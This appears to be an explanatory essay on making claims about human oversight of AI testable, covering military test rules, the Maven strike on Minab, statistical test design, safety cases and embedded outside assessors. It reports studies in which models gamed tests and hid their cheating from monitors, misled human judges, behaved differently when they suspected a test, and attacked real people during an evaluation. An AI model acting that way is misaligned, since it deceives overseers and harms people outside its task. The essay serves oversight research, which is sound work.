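The office's rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. Some of the research measures appear there. The manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", the kind of data that researchers collected from swarm commanders and from pilots in the L-29 jets. These data are meant to inform a system's development rather than to pass or fail it. Testers must also consider the Pentagon's five ethical principles and whether people can interpret the model's decisions.

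The manual allows developers to see one set of test examples but requires testers to keep a second set secret. The secret set can't share any examples with the data used in development, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs.

The most useful measures for human control are how often a system does something it was not meant to do and how quickly it responds to its user. An evaluator could use response time to test a stop command. But the manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a tester who measured only that would not learn whether the operator was overloaded.

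Until methods for testing them mature, the manual also excludes generative AI, including large language models, and reinforcement learning, the kind of AI that won DARPA's dogfighting contest. The exclusion accurately reflects the state of testing, but these are two of the kinds of AI that most need tests.

Two newer Department of Defense guidebooks cover testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025. The second, completed that September, covers autonomous systems and includes a section on Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2025). But CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Hawley's report, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, and recommends revising the measures as testers learn more.

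### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video and flags unusual activity for analysts. The US military used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

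The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

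Even if a person approved every target, that is weak evidence of how much control people had, because outsiders can't tell a quick glance from a long review without records of how long each approval took. A thousand targets in 24 hours would leave one team 86 seconds per target, which sounds too fast for careful review, but 20 teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war.

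They would also need to know how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected, and why. If a reviewer rejects none of 1,000 targets, the list may be excellent or she may not have looked at it. Rejecting 100 would at least show that she was able to reject targets, though she may have rejected the wrong ones. For Minab, the most important record may be the date of the information the reviewers saw. If that information was badly out of date, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike.

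## How could alignment researchers make claims about oversight testable?

Companies that build AI systems also promise that people can oversee them, but they often say only that "a human makes the final decision". No test result could contradict "humans can oversee this AI agent", because it doesn't specify which humans, what they are looking for or how often they may miss it. An oversight claim is specific enough for a test to disprove, because it states that particular people can detect, correct or stop particular failures of an AI system.

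### Writing a claim that can fail

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, to work on its customer payment software. Programmers review each change before it goes live. The table restates "our programmers oversee the agent" as a claim that a test could refute.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Overseers | Twenty of the company's programmers, each with at least two years' experience of this code |
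| Task | Approve or reject each change, working alone |
| Operating domain | This version of the agent with its current tools; changes of up to 300 lines to the payment program |
| Failures to catch | Faults that charge a wrong amount, leak customers' data or switch off a security check |
| Time and information | Ten minutes per change; the code, the results of automated tests and the agent's summary |
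| Comparison | The automated tests without the programmers |
| Threshold | At least 90% of faults caught, with 95% confidence; at most 5% of sound changes rejected |
| Refuting result | 436 or fewer of 500 planted faults caught, or clearly more than 5% of sound changes rejected |

The operating domain includes the agent's tools because they affect what it can do. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warned that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A review process that works for the model alone may fail once the agent can search the web and run its own programs.

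The comparison shows what the people contribute. Suppose the automated tests alone catch 440 of the 500 faults, and the programmers, who see the test results, catch those and 35 more. Together they catch 475, or 95%, but the programmers catch only 35 of the 60 faults that the tests missed, or 58%. If the agent learns to write code that passes the tests, the 58% is the relevant figure.

Researchers should write down which result would refute their claim before the test, so that they can't change the scoring after a disappointing result, as SoarTech's triage team did.

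### How many planted faults are enough?

To test the claim, experimenters plant known faults among the agent's changes and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the reviewers catch 95 of 100. That is above 90%, but reviewers who would catch slightly less than 90% in the long run could also do this well by luck. Wilson's formula, a standard way to allow for luck, gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

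lower limit = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faults caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96. If reviewers catch 95 of 100 faults, the lower limit is (0.950 + 0.019 − 0.047) / 1.038, or about 89%, so the test has not shown that they catch at least 90%. If they catch 475 of 500, also 95%, the lower limit rises to about 93%, which supports the claim.

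With 500 faults, the reviewers have to catch at least 464 to establish the claim. If they catch 436 or fewer, even the upper end of the interval is below 90%, which refutes the claim. Any number in between is inconclusive, and the company should report it that way.

Good reviewers can also fail a small test by chance. To pass a test with 100 faults, they would need to catch at least 96, and a team whose true detection rate is 95% would do so only about 44% of the time. The same team would almost always pass a test with 500 faults.

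The formula assumes that each fault is a separate trial. Suppose the experimenters instead made 25 versions each of 20 kinds of fault, and all 25 misses were of one kind, such as a rounding error in currency conversion. The test would be closer to 19 successes in 20, for which the lower limit is only about 76%. Reporting only the 95% average would also hide the fact that the reviewers missed every fault of that kind.

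A perfect record needs similar caution. Suppose the programmers press a stop button in 300 trials and the agent stops every time. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − failure rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

and comes to about 1%. If people press the button 2,000 times a year, the agent could still ignore it about 20 times.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

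A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, so the claim also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a month and 100 contain a serious fault. Reviewers who catch 95% of the faults and reject 5% of the sound changes will reject 95 faulty changes and 495 sound ones, so only about one rejection in six is justified. Reviewers who keep hearing that they rejected good code may start to approve doubtful changes, and the catch rate measured in the first week would no longer hold.

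The test also has to resemble normal work. If half the changes contain a planted fault, reviewers soon expect one and look harder than they normally would. If only 2% do, planting 500 faults takes 25,000 changes, and at ten minutes each the reviews take nearly 4,200 hours. A company could spread those reviews over several months by planting the faults in the reviewers' ordinary work, as long as someone removes any they miss before the changes go live.

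An average over a whole shift can hide a decline as reviewers tire. In a five-hour shift with 100 planted faults an hour, reviewers might catch 99, 98, 97, 94 and then 87. The total of 475 out of 500 passes, but the lower limit for the last hour alone is 79%. The company could cap shifts at four hours and include that cap in the claim.

Experimenters can plant only the faults they think of. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem when it built a monitor to detect models that cheat on tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. Those examples can't include cheating that nobody recognized, so UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

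### Judging work that the reviewer could not do

The programmers in the example could have written the agent's changes themselves, given time. As AI systems improve, people will increasingly have to judge work that is beyond their own abilities. Researchers simulate this by withholding something from the judge.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two language models that had the story quoted it to argue for different answers, and the person chose one of the answers. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw neither the story nor the debate.

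Outperforming people who had no information is an easy test. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a harder one. It compared debate between people who had read a story with advice from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the single expert. This test is closer to supervising an AI system that may be wrong, because the judge has to resist a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

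Hiding a story from a judge is an imperfect stand-in for a lack of skill, because a judge who can understand a quotation from the story may not understand a correct line from a physics proof. Results from reading tests may therefore overstate how well judges would do on technical work.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) is closer to the coding example. Contractors inserted bugs into code, and the researchers trained a language model to write criticisms of it. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. The people mainly reduced false alarms, which would not have been visible in a test that counted only caught bugs.

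Planted bugs may also be easier to spot than an agent's own. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers before and after training that rewarded answers people approve of. The training made the model better at convincing people, but not better at the tasks. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming problems. A test of the payment reviewers should therefore include real mistakes by the current agent, which experimenters could collect by spending far more than ten minutes per change on a sample of its work.

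### Safety cases for frontier models

A claim about the payment reviewers would cover one part of the argument that an AI system is safe. Developers have begun to set out the whole argument in a safety case, an assurance case whose claims concern safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

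Anthropic publishes risk reports that make similar arguments, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several. In the report reviewed in METR (2025), Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also stated which future models the argument would cover. This scope is a kind of operating domain, and readers can object if Anthropic relies on the argument for a model outside it.

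The central claims are harder to test than the one about programmers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence didn't establish it. As with 95 catches in 100, the claim may well be true, but the test hasn't shown it. METR also published a second review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It advised readers to start with the first review, which covers Anthropic's original argument, so they can see what an outsider's objections changed.

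Developers can't measure a "very low" risk of catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes, so they have to break it into smaller claims that tests could show to be false. A few of these claims now have numbers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese newspaper article, reports that OpenAI has a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A tester could easily check this, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to give the instruction. If a monitor took ten minutes to flag a problem and an engineer took five more to decide, the stop mechanism would account for less than 4% of the total delay. Stopping the output also doesn't undo commands the model has already sent to other computers.

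Other proposals still lack a numerical threshold. OpenAI, for example, has suggested that developers agree on safety checks before they build more capable systems, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

### Outside assessors

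A company that writes its own claim, runs the test and reports the result can favor itself at each step. In November 2025, outside groups could test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved what they published. OpenAI's sample contracts also treated their own terms as confidential.

Outside groups also usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before then. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. For example, a good monitor is of little use if it covers only some of the places where the developer runs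 its agents.

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on October 15. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the second, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on November 16. The terms for three of the teams appear in EconoTimes' article, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

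| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the company can hold back | Material in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
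| What the assessor can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that mattered |

The last row is the biggest improvement on 2025. METR used this right in its first published assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing but can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that no redactions important to its conclusions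 remained except where it noted them.

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closest to a list of claims that could be proved false. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim that models have made none. Finding no attempts is harder to interpret, because the result depends on what share of attempts the monitors catch. If they catch half, they have a 50% chance of missing a single attempt and a 3% chance of missing five in a row. Apollo therefore needs a measured detection rate before it can conclude much from finding no attempts.

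Critics think OpenAI gives assessors too little access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

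Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more basic objection. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners have legal authority. DARPA hired its own evaluators, and the teams under test could not send them away. But DARPA published little of what some of those evaluators found, including in the air combat program. The right to disclose refusals and redactions gives the public information it did not get from those tests, though it can't force a company to grant access.

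### Machines that notice a test

The defense programs assumed that a machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That was reasonable for a neural network that steers a plane using camera images, because it responds only to those images. A general-purpose model can read its instructions and infer from details, such as customer names that look invented, that the task is a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

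A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's audit, and a judge model scored each one. In 43% of them, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The model might have acted more safely because of the test, or only changed something harmless.

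Researchers could measure how suspecting a test changes a model's behavior by giving it the same tasks with and without signs of a test. The difficulty is finding enough trials in which the model doesn't suspect one. If it raises the possibility of a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only 40 trials remain. Even if it never misbehaves in those 40, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as 7%. It may also have suspected a test in some of them without mentioning it.

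Test awareness is a far greater threat to claims about how often the agent inserts faults on purpose than to claims about how well reviewers catch them. The test of the payment reviewers measures whether people find faults already planted in the code, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would have noticed the test. The results would mislead only if the agent's real faults were harder to spot than the planted ones. A company that relies on reviewers to catch faults most needs claims about how well they do so.

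A second reply is to treat good and bad behavior in tests differently. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. By the same logic, good behavior from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

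Companies can also watch models outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use and runs AI agents that look for misbehavior. This avoids artificial scenarios, but it depends on monitors that can catch misbehavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". When a company changes a model, researchers should therefore stop relying on a monitor's measured catch rate until someone measures it again.

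### Measures that training spoils

Unlike a weapon's software, which usually isn't trained on its own acceptance test, language models are often trained on scores similar to those their developers later use to judge them. A score can then improve even when the behavior it is meant to measure does not.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. A second model could often detect this by reading the reasoning, where the first model stated its plans openly. The researchers then added a training penalty for reasoning that the second model flagged. With enough of this training, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention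 to do so. A count of openly stated plans would have shown an apparent improvement in honesty, even though the written reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model was doing.

People's approval can fail in the same way, as it did with the reviewers in the study by Wen and colleagues. Apollo reports that in its joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favored their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

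One response is to keep the measure out of training. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A company could also keep the planted faults secret from the team that trains the coding agent, much as the Pentagon's manual requires testers to hold back a second set of examples.

Even with secrecy, a score can be too high if the company also uses the measure to choose between models. Suppose engineers build ten versions of a monitor, each of which would catch 90% of faults in the long run, and test every version on 100 faults. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically catch 94 or 95. If the company picks that version and reports its score, it will overstate how well the monitor works, even though nobody trained on the test. Testing the chosen version again on new faults fixes this, but requires finding more faults.

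### No fixed operating domain

A reconnaissance drone has a permitted area, a maximum wind speed and a list of things to photograph. People use a general-purpose model for tasks as different as writing software and drafting contracts, so there is no comparable list of conditions to test.

Developers can respond by making claims about particular uses, as in the payment example, but each claim then covers only part of what the agent does. Suppose 70% of the agent's faults occur in changes that fit the stated domain, where reviewers catch at least 93% of them, and nobody has tested the reviewers on other changes. The company can then claim only that reviewers catch at least 65% of all faults (0.7 × 93%). The true figure is probably higher, but the other 30% of faults could include some in long changes to unfamiliar code, where reviewers are likely to do worst.

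METR's report on the four companies assesses each company as a whole instead of each model. This suits questions about procedures, such as whether anyone reads a monitor's alerts at night, because the procedures apply to every use. A company-wide assessment can't replace the narrower tests, since a company with excellent procedures may still employ reviewers who miss half the faults in a particular kind of code.

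Software can also keep the agent inside the tested domain, just as a run-time monitor checks the conditions behind a proof. It could refuse any change of more than 300 lines or send it to a second reviewer. Other limits are much harder to enforce than a line count. If the claim excludes changes that affect customers' data, the software has to recognize such changes, including a harmless-looking edit to a shared file that another program uses to decide who can see an account. Whoever builds that check will also need to test it with planted faults.
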